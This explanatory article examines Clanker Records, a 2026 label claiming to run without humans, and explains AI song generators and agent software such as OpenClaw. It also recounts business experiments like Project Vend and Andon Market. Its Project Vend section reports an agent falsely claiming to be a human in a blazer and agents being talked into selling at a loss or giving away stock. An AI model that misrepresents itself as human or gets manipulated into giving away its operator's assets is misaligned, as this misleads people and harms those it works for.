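# Clanker Records and its claim to be a record label without humans

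## What Clanker Records announced and what reporters could check

Clanker Records, a self-described record label, introduced itself to the music press by email in May 2026. The sender claimed to be an AI agent, meaning a language model with a goal, a memory and tools such as an email account and a web browser, which takes many steps in a row without a person prompting each one. The email said that the label's artists were also AI, and that its debut album would go to other AI agents about a week before people could hear it.

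A record label is usually a business that chooses, pays for, releases and promotes recordings and collects the income from them. Clanker Records made news in 2026 by claiming to have no humans at all. Heavy use of AI alone would hardly have been news, since musicians have used software in the studio for decades and labels use it in the office. Music Ally, a trade publication for the music business, received the email and reported on it. A couple of other writers then covered the story, adding jokes, doubts and a little new information.

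### One email, retold

The fullest retelling is *The artists are AI. I'm an AI agent*, Beth Simpson's (2026) article for the musicians' website MusicRadar. She evidently wrote it on 6 May, since she calls 7 May "tomorrow". Her quotations from the email, which she takes from Music Ally, are in the first person. The sender claims to run the label and promises that "there are no humans in the creative or operational chain". The sender also calls Clanker the "first fully AI-native label running a complete release" and contrasts it with musicians who use AI as a tool. At Clanker, the sender says, AI is "the artist, the label, the management, and the press contact writing this email".

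The broadcaster Alan Cross quotes the same passages in an undated blog post, *The AI label is run by AI and only releases AI music*, and calls them a press release. He does not say whether he received it himself or took the wording from another outlet, so Music Ally remains the only publication known to have received the email.

An email like this is weak evidence of who wrote it. A person can type "I'm an AI agent" or have a language model write it, and software can send the email. In the week after Simpson's article, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) described in *Laying it on thick* a sharp rise in promotional email. He attributed it to people with something to promote telling an AI to find 500 writers, bloggers and YouTubers, compose a custom message for each, and send it from their account. Sloan objects to these emails as dishonest. Clanker's email, if a machine did write it, was at least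 open about that. But a recipient can't tell from the text alone whether an agent acted on its own or followed a person's instructions.

Other people were soon getting email from senders who introduced themselves as software. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reported such messages in September in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One of his readers wondered how to encourage bots to keep identifying themselves, which nothing compels them to do. The Clanker email raises the opposite problem, because nothing stops a person from posing as an agent.

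### The countdown and the preview link

The album was *Straight Outta Crompton*, by an act called CWA, short for "Clankers With Attitude". On the label's website, Simpson found a countdown to the record's release to bots, apparently at midnight on 7 May. Cross gives the human release date as 15 May. The agents were therefore to have the record to themselves for seven or eight days, depending on whether midnight meant the start or end of 7 May. During that time, Cross writes, they could "listen" to it, discuss it and share it on a network for AIs that he calls "Molt". He presumably means Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are meant only to watch.

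Music Ally wrote to the label and asked to hear the album. According to Simpson's retelling, it received a preview link in reply, which led to a CAPTCHA, a test that checks whether a visitor is human. Someone at Music Ally passed the test and reached a page that read "Get The F*ck Out".

Clanker's site threw out visitors who passed its CAPTCHA, a good joke on the test's normal use, which is to let people in and keep software out. One of the agent emails that Schneier wrote about seems to have been a complaint about that normal use. A reader summarized it as a plea for a way past CAPTCHAs for agents that behave well and identify themselves as agents.

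The episode is weak evidence that the label runs without humans. A web developer could quickly build the trap without AI, using a standard CAPTCHA and a rude page behind it. The trap also wouldn't work as a way to screen for AI agents, because a visitor who fails to find the buses might be an agent, a much simpler program or a person with poor eyesight. Simpson does not report what a visitor who failed would have seen. The label's reply to Music Ally could have come from an agent, a person or an automatic responder.

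The joke also works only if a human falls for it. The countdown is mostly for humans too, since an agent could simply have received a date. The design of the site suggests that whoever planned the campaign was thinking about how it would look to journalists, even though the supposed first audience was software. This does not settle who did the planning, because a language model trying to get press coverage might well arrive at the same jokes.

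### The names

"Clanker" is an insult for robots. The science fiction writer William Tenn used it in print as early as 1958 for the robots of old films, but its modern use began with *Star Wars*. In the 2005 video game *Republic Commando*, and later in the animated series *The Clone Wars*, human soldiers call the battle droids they are fighting "clankers". In 2025 the word came into general use for delivery robots, chatbots and any other AI software that people found irritating. That year a US senator, Ruben Gallego, promoted a bill on automated call centres by promising that people would not have to talk to a clanker if they did not want to.

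The name CWA also plays on N.W.A, a hip-hop group from Compton, California, and one of the founding acts of gangsta rap. N.W.A's initials stand for a racial slur, which its Black members used for themselves, followed by "Wit Attitudes". CWA replaces the slur with the insult for machines, so that a machine (or someone pretending to be one) adopts a hostile word with pride, as N.W.A did. The album title adds an "r" to N.W.A's *Straight Outta Compton*. Crompton is part of the town of Shaw and Crompton in Greater Manchester, but neither Simpson nor Cross reports whether the label had the place in mind.

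Some people find the comparison with racism offensive, and the argument was already going on when the album came out. In *Clanker* (2026), a blog post from late May, a programmer defends using the word in place of "agent". Readers of an earlier post had complained that it sounded like a slur, and one had said it was close to the n-word. The programmer replied that the word was useful because it creates distance from a machine that is not a person, a co-worker or a friend. Clanker Records uses the same word for nearly the opposite purpose, to give software a personality and a grievance.

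In a second post, *Today's weirdest record release is from an AI-operated record label*, Cross counts thirteen tracks on the CWA album, which may be part of the parody too. In MusicBrainz, an open database of recordings, the entry *Straight Outta Compton (explicit)* lists thirteen tracks for N.W.A's 1989 CD and ten for the original vinyl. If the match is deliberate, whoever made the CWA record worked from the CD. But many albums have thirteen tracks, and Cross gives no song titles that would show whether the new tracks follow the old ones. Even a perfect match would not show whether a person or a language model made the album, since either could recite N.W.A's track list.

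### What the press made of it

Simpson is skeptical. She writes that an AI label with an audience of robots is reality in 2026, or at least seems to be. She wonders whether the music will be any good and whether CWA will turn out to be "a pair of geeks having a laugh", or else the KLF in disguise. The KLF were a British duo who had a run of hit singles around 1990 and a long record of pranks on the music industry. She neither offers nor claims to have evidence for either theory.

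Cross is more tired than suspicious. In his first post he asks what the point of the label is, whether it is a proof of concept or a marketing gimmick, and whether the world needs it. In his second, on the day of the human release, he calls the label "the very definition of a solution to a problem that doesn't exist" and begs it to stop. He is judging whether such a label is worth having, and his criticism would apply whether or not a person was running it.

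A more important difference between his two posts is how they present the label's claim. The first quotes the press release's line about there being no humans, while the second states in Cross's own voice that no humans are involved anywhere in the chain of command. He reports no interview, document or test between the two posts that would justify stating the claim as fact. In the second post, Cross also writes that bots review the album and comment on it, but he neither quotes a review nor mentions where to read one, so readers cannot tell whether he saw any.

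None of these accounts describes how any song sounds. Simpson, writing before the release, says Music Ally was denied access at the preview link. Cross wrote on release day but does not claim to have played the record. Reporters could therefore confirm only an email, a website with a countdown, a reply containing a link and a page with an insult on it, all of which came from the label's own publicity.

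Searches up to early December 2026 found no statement of who set up Clanker Records, no review of the album by a named critic and no listing for it on a streaming service such as Spotify, Deezer or Apple Music. Failing to find a listing is weak evidence that none exists, because a record by an unknown act can sit on those services for years without anyone writing about it. It is a bit more interesting that nobody appears to have claimed responsibility, since pranksters often want credit eventually and a company promoting a product usually wants it sooner. But if it was a joke, whoever made it may have thought a few days of mild attention too little to be worth claiming credit for.

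### The work of a label and the meaning of "no humans"

The email usefully divides a label's work into a creative chain and an operational chain. The creative chain covers the steps in making the record, which are the concept, lyrics, music, choice between takes, track order and artwork. The operational chain keeps the label going and consists of opening accounts, agreeing contracts, making and receiving payments, uploading the recordings, getting publicity and answering the press.

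The MusicBrainz credits for N.W.A's CD show how many people these chains used to need, even at a small independent label. They are useful to compare with what is known about CWA.

| Job | N.W.A's CD | CWA's album, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the music | Dr. Dre and Yella | AI, according to the email; no software named |
| Executive producer | Eazy-E | Nothing reported |
| Mastering (the final adjustment of the sound) | Brian Gardner and Bernie Grundman | Nothing reported |
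| Art direction and photography | Helane Freeman and Eric Poppleton | Nothing reported |
| Label | Ruthless and Priority | Clanker Records; owner unnamed |
| Release in other countries | Licences to several labels, including 4th and Broadway/Island in the UK | Nothing reported |
| Publicity | Not in the credits | An AI agent, according to the email |

The blanks in the last column show that the email's only support for its claim about the whole chain is a short list of job titles, with no account of how the jobs were done. The blanks don't mean that people did the jobs in those rows, because software can do some of them and a record that exists only online can skip others.

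Whether the claim is true also depends on what "no humans" means. It could mean no human performers. In that case a song generator (a model that turns a text description and lyrics into a finished recording with vocals and instruments) supplies everything the listener hears, while people may still write the prompts, pick the best takes and run the business. Labels of this kind are not rare. Indie Hoy, a Spanish-language music site, reported on All Music Works, a company in Spain that it presented as the first label made up of wholly AI-generated artists. A team of graphic designers, producers and other specialists supervised the AI's work. Zinstrel's *AI Record Labels Are Proliferating. But What Are They?*, a newsletter article, describes more of these labels, some with one creator behind many invented artists and some with many creators under one name. If Clanker Records lacked only human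 performers, it was one of a growing number of such labels, and its claim to be the first was wrong.

A stronger claim is that humans made no decisions once the system was running. On this version, a person sets the goal, opens the accounts and puts in some money, then leaves the agent to write, generate, select, upload and promote. The internet radio station for AI music described in MusicRadar's *Give your agent a music career* comes fairly close to this. Agents make and submit the tracks, and an algorithm, rather than a programme director, sets the playlist according to plays, likes, tips and purchases. But a human developer built the station, and some of the plays and tips that the algorithm uses may come from people.

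The strongest claim would be that Clanker Records had no human operator at all, meaning that no person or company set up its agent, paid for it or could switch it off.

The email rules out the mildest of these meanings because it describes the label's management and press office as AI, not only its singers. It doesn't go as far as claiming that the label has no human operator, though it is easy to read it that way. An AI agent could truthfully write that no human takes part in the label's daily work even if a person pays for the system each month. The natural reading is therefore that people made no decisions once the system was running.

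Even that depends on when the agent is supposed to have started running the label. The most distinctive thing about the record is the idea of parodying N.W.A with a group of resentful robots. The agent may have come up with this idea after someone told it to start a label and get noticed, or the idea may have been in its instructions from the beginning. In the second case, the label could still claim that nobody had intervened since the launch, but a person would have done part of the creative work by supplying the concept.

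## How software makes an album without musicians

No matter who thought of parodying N.W.A with robots, software could have turned the idea into a finished album by May 2026. A language model can write the lyrics, a song generator can supply the singing and playing, and other programs can pick the takes, adjust the sound and draw a cover. Neither Simpson nor Cross names the generator that Clanker Records used, but researchers and companies have published plenty about how such tools work and where people usually step in.

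Lyrics are probably the easiest part to leave to software. A song generator typically needs the lyrics, with verses and choruses labelled, and a short description of the style, such as "fast 1980s rap, two male voices, drum machine, funk guitar". A language model can write both from one instruction. In *LeVo 2*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 310,000 sets of lyrics to train their song generator. Most of a parody's jokes would be in the lyrics, but neither Simpson nor Cross quotes any of CWA's.

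### From text to sound

The main obstacle to generating a CD-quality recording used to be the sheer quantity of numbers it contains. At 48 kHz, a common studio standard, each second of stereo sound takes 48,000 numbers for each of its two channels. Jukebox, a system from 2020, could produce whole songs with singing, but they sounded poor and took hours to make, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026). Newer generators compress music heavily and work mostly on the compressed version.

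Most AI music generators are based on two designs that became established in 2023. In one, a language model predicts a song as a series of tokens, each standing for a short stretch of sound, much as a chatbot predicts words. In the other, called diffusion, a neural network starts with random noise and gradually turns it into music. Many recent systems combine the two, using a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to produce the sound.

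ACE-Step 1.5, which anyone can download and run, is a combined system of this kind. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) describe its main parts in *ACE-Step 1.5* in enough detail to trace how it makes a song.

A pair of neural networks handles compression. The encoder shrinks each second of music into 25 vectors (lists of 64 numbers each), and the decoder turns vectors back into sound. Gong and colleagues trained the pair until the output was nearly indistinguishable from the input.

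To make a new song, a language model first writes a plan. From a request as vague as a single sentence, it can produce the lyrics, tempo, key, length and structure. It then writes a series of codes that sketch the music itself, five for each second, from a vocabulary of about 64,000. As with words in a chatbot's answer, each code depends on the text and on all the codes before it. For a three-minute track, which has 900 codes, the probability of a whole plan is

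P(c₁, …, c₉₀₀ | text) = P(c₁ | text) × P(c₂ | c₁, text) × … × P(c₉₀₀ | c₁, …, c₈₉₉, text).

A diffusion model then fills in the sound, using the codes, the lyrics and the description as guides. Its training method, flow matching, is fairly simple in its standard form. Take the vectors x of an existing recording and a set of random numbers ε of the same size, and blend them:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the blend is clean music, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the guides, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the music to the noise. To generate a song, the program starts with pure noise and takes steps in the opposite direction. The original model needed 50 steps, but Gong and colleagues trained a faster version that needs four to eight. The decoder then turns the finished vectors into a stereo recording, with the voices and instruments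 already mixed.

The arithmetic for a three-minute track, or 180 seconds, shows how much the compression saves.

| Form of the track | Rate | Total for three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo waveform | 48,000 numbers a second in each of two channels | 17,280,000 numbers |
| Compressed vectors | 25 a second, with 64 numbers in each | 4,500 vectors, or 288,000 numbers |
| Positions the diffusion model handles, after pairing the vectors | 12.5 a second | 2,250 positions |
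| Codes in the plan | 5 a second | 900 codes |

Gong and colleagues give the compression as 1,920-fold, which is the drop from 48,000 time steps a second to 25. Since each vector holds 64 numbers and covers both channels, the count of numbers falls only 60-fold. The plan is much smaller still. Each of its 900 codes is chosen from 64,000 and takes about 16 bits to store, so the plan takes up about 1,800 bytes, about as much as 300 words of English. The codes carry much of the melody and rhythm, and the diffusion model has to supply the rest of the sound.

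This makes generation very fast. Gong and colleagues report generating a full song in less than two seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, and in less than ten on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The diffusion model also starts from new random noise each time, so the same lyrics and description can yield any number of different recordings.

LeVo 2, another generator, uses 25 tokens a second in each of three streams, one for the whole mix, one for the vocals and one for the accompaniment. Its language models therefore produce 13,500 tokens for a three-minute track, compared with 900 codes for ACE-Step 1.5. The stream for the whole mix keeps the vocals and accompaniment together, while the other two add detail that a single stream would blur. Qwen-Music, released in July 2026, also passes a language model's plan to a diffusion model. According to the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026),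 the sound improves if the diffusion model gets the lyrics and description as well as the plan.

Suno and its commercial rivals may use similar designs, but Lei and colleagues note that the companies haven't disclosed their methods.

### What the commercial generators could do

More than 100 million people had tried Suno by February 2026. On 26 March, about six weeks before the Clanker email, the company released version 5.5, which could generate full songs and learn a user's style from as few as six uploaded tracks, according to Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026). This would help an invented act sound consistent across all thirteen tracks. Google's rival tool, Lyria 3 Pro, made songs of up to about three minutes with vocals, verses and choruses. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands Lyria 3 Pro music tool across products*, reported its launch on the same day as Suno's.

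Professional listeners found such systems decent but not outstanding. In May 2026 Lei and colleagues had 20 music professionals rate 100 Chinese and 100 English songs from each of several generators on a scale from 1 to 10. For overall musicality, Suno v5 scored 5.72, Mureka v8 5.69 and MiniMax Music 2.5+ 5.22. LeVo 2, which is free to download and which none of the raters had helped build, scored 5.48. The professionals rated no human recordings, so it is hard to say how far 5.72 falls short of what an ordinary album would score.

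The generators also garbled some words. Speech-recognition software found errors in 12.4% of the speech sounds in Suno v5's songs and 7.8% in MiniMax's, although some of these errors could be the software's own mistakes in transcribing singing.

The tools have since become easier to direct. Suno launched v6 on 9 September 2026, along with the less predictable v6-wild and the free v6-mini. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno built v6 from scratch and is retiring its older models. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), a user can now ask in plain language for a gospel choir in the chorus, or change "love" to "light" in one line, without altering the rest of the song. Users can start from a picture, a video or a voice memo as well as text. Google's newer model, Lyria 3.5, reached the Gemini app and Google's service for developers on 4 September,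 according to McNeal's *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (2026).

### Generating songs without a person at the screen

To run without humans, a label needs a music generator that other software can operate. Software normally operates another program through an API, which lets it send requests and get results back. Google has offered an API for full songs since it launched Lyria 3 Pro, and its *Generate music with Lyria 3.5* shows developers how to request a song with vocals and timed lyrics.

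In July 2026 Suno still had no official public API and was only inviting developers to express interest in one, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno explores developer API*. Outside developers had built unofficial ones, and an agent that can control a web browser could also try using Suno's website as a person would. Suno's terms are plainly written for people, however. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to terms of service, recorded a September rule barring users under 13.

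An agent can also come with a built-in music tool. OpenClaw is a program for running AI agents, and its *Music generation* describes a tool that lets an agent request a track from Google or MiniMax. OpenClaw runs the job in the background and wakes the agent when the track is ready, typically after 30 seconds to three minutes.

The example settings in OpenClaw's documentation specify a Google model that makes only 30-second clips, so a thirteen-track album made with them would last six and a half minutes. An agent that notices this limit can name another model in its request.

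ACE-Step 1.5 runs on a home computer with less than 4 GB of graphics memory, so an agent on that computer could produce songs all day without a Suno or Google account. By the time of the email, an agent had at least two ways to produce songs without a person at the screen. MusicRadar's report on Claw-fm, a radio station where agents submit the tracks, suggests that some agents were already making music in early 2026.

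### The Deezer listening test

Casual listeners often can't tell the results from human music. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for the streaming service Deezer (2025). They were aged 18 to 65 and lived in the US, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and Ipsos used quotas to make the sample resemble each country's population. The participants first heard three tracks, two by AI and one by humans, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer reports that 97% failed.

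The 97% who failed may still have some ability to tell AI music from human music. Deezer's announcement doesn't explain the scoring, but passing presumably meant getting all three tracks right, so someone who got two right would have failed. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants passed. If the scoring did work this way, people did much worse than chance, so something about these tracks probably misled them (or many people answered that they didn't know, if that was an option).

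The choice of human track may partly explain why listeners struggled to tell the songs apart. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. A listener who didn't know the song could easily mistake it for an AI imitation of a recording from that era.

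Three rock tracks are too few to show how often AI music passes as human. Deezer also has an interest in the result because it promotes its own software for detecting AI tracks. Still, the survey is good evidence that some AI songs could fool a large and varied audience well before v6 came out. CWA had less need to pass as human than most AI acts, since its label advertised the music as machine-made.

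### Choosing among 130 takes

Fooling a listener with one good track is easier than making an album of them, because generators are inconsistent. Serious users often make many versions of a song and keep one. They also write and rewrite the prompt, fix weak parts and decide the order of the tracks. Some in the music business have begun to treat these choices as artistry, though they can look like a small contribution next to singing or playing. In July 2025 Hallwood Media signed imoliver, whose songs were among the most popular on Suno. The Fader's *A record label becomes the first to sign “AI music designer”* (2025) quotes the press release calling imoliver a "human music designer".

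Suno's chief executive also stresses the human role. "The best music starts with a human," Shulman (2026) writes in *Suno v5.5*. Suno has a commercial interest in that view because it sells subscriptions to people.

Suppose a label wants thirteen tracks and generates ten three-minute takes of each, for 130 candidates. ACE-Step 1.5 could generate them all in under four and a half minutes on an A100. Playing them all once would take six and a half hours, and a person comparing them properly would have to replay many of them. Choosing one take of each track gives ten trillion possible albums, and the thirteen tracks on each can be arranged in about 6.2 billion orders.

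An agent could keep the first take of everything, but then neither a human nor the agent would have chosen the takes, and the album would include any garbled words and dull choruses that came up. To be an artist in any demanding sense, the label's AI would need some way to tell a good take from a bad one.

Older automatic measures are not much help. The most common one, the Fréchet Audio Distance, compares the statistics of a batch of generated music with those of a reference collection, which makes it awkward for picking a single take. Modrzejewski and colleagues also report that it agrees only weakly with human preferences in music.

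Newer scoring programs learn from listeners' ratings. The *SongEval* (2025) data set contains 2,399 full songs that 16 people with musical training rated for coherence, memorability, natural phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. Programs trained on these ratings predicted listeners' opinions better than older measures did. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entries in a later competition clearly beat the organizers' baseline at predicting how people would rate AI songs. *SongBench* (2026) presents another scoring system, whose scores agree closely with those of experts.

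Lei and colleagues come closest to testing the choice a label would face. While training LeVo 2, they had it generate ten candidates for each set of lyrics and used a scoring program to pick a better and a worse one. They had also compared the program's scores with experts' opinions. The experts agreed with the program on about 73% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.2 points and 90% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 points, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

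An accuracy of 73% is useful for making an album, but not reassuring. If the program chose between two takes of each of the thirteen songs, and the takes were always 0.2 points apart, experts would prefer the rejected take on three or four of them. The best two of ten takes may well be closer than that. Lei and colleagues didn't fully trust the program either. They also checked with human listeners during training, so that LeVo 2 would not learn to make songs that the program scored highly but people didn't like, and they relied on the 20 professionals for the final judgment of musical quality.

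Their caution looks justified when the professionals' ratings are set beside the automatic scores that Gong and colleagues obtained with the SongEval software.

| Generator | Automatic musicality score (Gong and colleagues) | Professionals' rating out of 10 (Lei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Suno v5 | 4.62 | 5.72 |
| HeartMuLa | 4.55 | 4.07 |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 3.79 | 2.95 |
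| LeVo (first version) | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| YuE | 2.80 | 3.05 |

The two columns use different scales and different songs, so only the rankings and rough gaps are worth comparing. Both sets of scores have the same top three, but the software scores ACE-Step 1.5 slightly above Suno v5, while the professionals score it almost a full point below. Gong and colleagues' own blind listening test also placed ACE-Step 1.5 below Suno v5. Automatic scoring seems fairly good at separating strong songs from weak ones but much less reliable at comparing strong ones, where a producer's taste matters most.

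Software can catch some faults more easily than dullness. ACE-Step 1.5 can check how well the singing follows the lyrics, using a measure that Gong and colleagues say correlates more than 95% with human judgments. It can also rank a batch of candidates by its own internal scores. An agent could use such a lyric check to throw out takes with missing lines, then rank the rest with a SongEval-style program. It could also send the audio to a language model that accepts sound, as Lei and colleagues did when they had Gemini rate how well songs matched the requested genre and emotion.

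None of these measures was designed to find the funniest take of a robot parody, so a rapper who sounds slightly wrong might score badly but still suit CWA perfectly.

### Editing, mastering and the cover

Once the takes are chosen, software can also repair them. ACE-Step 1.5 can regenerate one passage and leave the rest alone, separate a voice from its backing, or add an instrument. According to Contrary Research, Suno had editing tools before v6, including a feature that makes subtle variations of a clip and a studio program for its top subscribers. Making an edit is easier for an agent than noticing that a song needs one, for example because the second verse drags.

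Mastering is more routine. Generated tracks are already mixed, but thirteen of them may differ in loudness and tone. Automatic mastering services have existed since the 2010s, and a program can measure each track's loudness and adjust it to match the others. A human engineer might do a better job, but a record is playable without one.

Choosing the running order takes judgment, but an agent can draw on information such as each song's lyrics, tempo and key. If CWA's thirteen tracks do follow N.W.A's CD, their order was already set in the 1980s.

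OpenClaw's *Media overview* lists image tools alongside the music ones, so the agent that requested the songs could also request a cover picture. It could then have another model describe the picture to check that the title is spelled correctly.

### How much of "no humans" the music allows

It is now easy to make an album without anyone singing or playing a note, as it was in May 2026. People's performances may still have shaped the sound. Suno, for example, trained v6 partly on music licensed from Warner, so the model learned from the singers and players on those recordings.

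An album with no human decisions after the start is also possible. An agent can run software for every step. The software is weakest at choosing the takes, but bad choices would only make the album likely to be worse. Clanker's claim about its creative chain is therefore believable but unproven, because the album would look much the same from outside if a person had listened to 130 takes over a weekend and kept the thirteen funniest.

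Making the songs can't remove the human operator. Google's generator needs an account, and ACE-Step 1.5 needs a computer that belongs to somebody.

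## How an AI agent could run the label's office

Clanker's agent supposedly ran the office too. An agent can send a label's emails and update its website itself, whereas a chatbot can only write the emails and web pages for a person to send or post.

By the time of Clanker's email, anyone with a computer and some patience could set up such an agent. OpenClaw, the free program whose music tool requests songs from Google or MiniMax, came out in late January 2026. By May it had 373,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. That made it one of the fastest-growing projects in the site's history, according to *OpenClaw*, a page in an online guide to agent software. Neither Simpson nor Cross reports what software Clanker Records used, so OpenClaw is only an example of what was available.

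### From an instruction to a sent email

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around the model turns it into an agent. Mazouchi's field guide to agent systems divides OpenClaw into five parts: a gateway that carries messages in and out, the model, the tools, the memory, and a timer called the heartbeat.

Music Ally's request to hear the album shows how the parts fit together. An agent running on OpenClaw could handle it like this:

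1. The timer wakes the agent, which checks its inbox and finds the request.
2. OpenClaw assembles a prompt for the model. It contains the agent's standing instructions, notes from memory, recent messages and a list of the tools the agent may use.
3. The model replies with its next action, such as a search of the mailbox for earlier messages from Music Ally. This is a tool call.
4. OpenClaw runs the search and adds the result to the prompt.
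5. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses another action, perhaps sending a reply with a preview link. The program keeps going round steps 3 to 5 until the model has no more actions to request.
6. OpenClaw saves a record of what happened, and the agent stops until the next message or wake-up.

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* splits the same process into seven stages. One of them loads "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs, only when the agent needs them. A label could keep one skill for writing to journalists and another for updating its website. It could also run a separate agent for each, so that the one reading strangers' email had no power to change the site.

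The standing instructions are plain text, and the operator normally writes or at least approves them. OpenClaw has a file called SOUL.md for the agent's identity. A few lines there could produce most of what reporters saw from Clanker: "You run a record label with no humans. You are proud of this and rude to people. Get press coverage."

The model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw stores the agent's memory in text files on the operator's computer, where the operator can read and edit them. The guide that counts OpenClaw's stars stresses that these files stay on that computer. But the agent usually still depends on an outside company to run the model, and ClawDocs' *Core concepts* notes that text from memory is sent to whichever company runs the model as part of the prompts.

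The agent's memory is also limited by the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenClaw condenses older parts of a long conversation to make room. The condensed version may include the fact that the agent wrote to some journalists but leave out their names. The full list could still be in a file, but the agent would have to check it to avoid writing to the same journalists again.

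The heartbeat makes an agent seem to act on its own initiative. OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The agent then reads a checklist and does any task that is due, or stays silent if there is none. The half-hourly setting would have woken an agent 384 times, without anyone typing anything, between 7 May, when Clanker's countdown ended, and the human release date on 15 May.

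A half-hourly timer is too imprecise for a midnight release, because the agent might not wake until 12:29 a.m. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* therefore recommends the heartbeat for jobs such as checking an inbox, but a separate scheduled task for anything with an exact time.

### What access the office jobs need

An agent can use only the accounts and tools that it has access to. For the jobs that Clanker claimed, the arrangements would normally look something like this:

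| Job | Access the agent needs | Who normally grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to journalists | An email account, and web search to find names and addresses | The operator opens the account and connects it |
| Answering a request for a preview | The same mailbox, the finished recordings and somewhere online to put them | The operator connects the storage |
| Keeping the website | A web address, a hosting account and permission to change the files | The operator pays for both and hands over a password or key |
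| Planning the release | A calendar or scheduled tasks, a record of finished work, and an account for delivering the music | The operator, plus any outside company that has to accept the label as a customer |

A person must first set up the agent. According to the freeCodeCamp guide, this requires an API key (a code that lets software use a company's model at the account holder's expense), a phone with WhatsApp for talking to the agent, and a machine that stays on, such as an old desktop. The person also needs to be fairly comfortable typing commands and editing settings files. After this setup, the person can leave the agent alone until something breaks, which freeCodeCamp warns will happen eventually.

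Agents can sometimes get further access for themselves. The agents that ran a shop and a café in 2026 opened accounts with suppliers and hired staff. But the shop's agent could not create an account on the discussion site Hacker News, even with permission.

Companies have begun to sell AI agents that do a label's office work. TinyFish's *House Label* advertises agents for press kits, press relations, marketing, royalties, grant applications and booking. The listing gives no results, so it is hard to know how well they work. It also describes House Label as the first agentic music label, which would conflict with any claim by Clanker to be first.

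Clanker's visible office work was at the easy end of that range. An agent in May 2026 could plausibly have written the email, answered the reply and built a web page with a timer and a rude message. Running a business for months is harder, and several companies had tried using agents to do it.

### Project Vend

The best-known attempt to have an AI agent run a business began with a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked on it with Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius.

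Willison quotes part of Claudius's standing instructions in *Project Vend*. Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service.

Claudius lost money over time. Anthropic, which announced the experiment in June 2025, admits that its own employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Because an agent can be wrong about whether it is a person, Clanker's email would be weak evidence about who else was involved, even if an agent did write it.

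For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used a newer model and gave Claudius a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable and mostly stopped having weekly losses. People were still heavily involved. Andon Labs handled the logistics, and Anthropic's staff were the customers and also took part in the agents' Slack channels.

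Colleagues are also fairly easy customers, despite their requests for tungsten cubes. Andon Labs supplied the hardware and software for another AI vending machine, which went bankrupt after reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A label's agent would face similar requests, since much of its work is answering strangers who want things for free.

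### A shop with a lease

Within a year of announcing the fridge, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

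The agent designed the shop's brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It watched the shop through security cameras and dealt with people by email and phone.

By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. A reporter for SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to order a root beer from Luna by telephone even though a clerk was standing at the counter, and Luna at first mistook the brand name, "Olipop", for "lollipop". The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

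Accounts differ on how much Luna decided. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's thirteenth day, no human approved in advance that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards or the changes to the staff schedule. Luna took broken tools, missing abilities and strategic questions to "the Board", apparently its contacts at Andon Labs. The SFGate reporter wrote in September that Luna needed humans to rubber-stamp any decision it made. Felix Carson, the clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

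These may all be partly right. An agent can order greeting cards without permission while people decide anything that could hurt someone or end in court. Stan's account of a worker's dismissal in August fits that division. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

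The policy was in storage the whole time, but Luna didn't look for it, so a person did. Andon Labs also legally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay. Luna's role was like that of a manager whom the owner supervises fairly closely.

### A café and four radio stations

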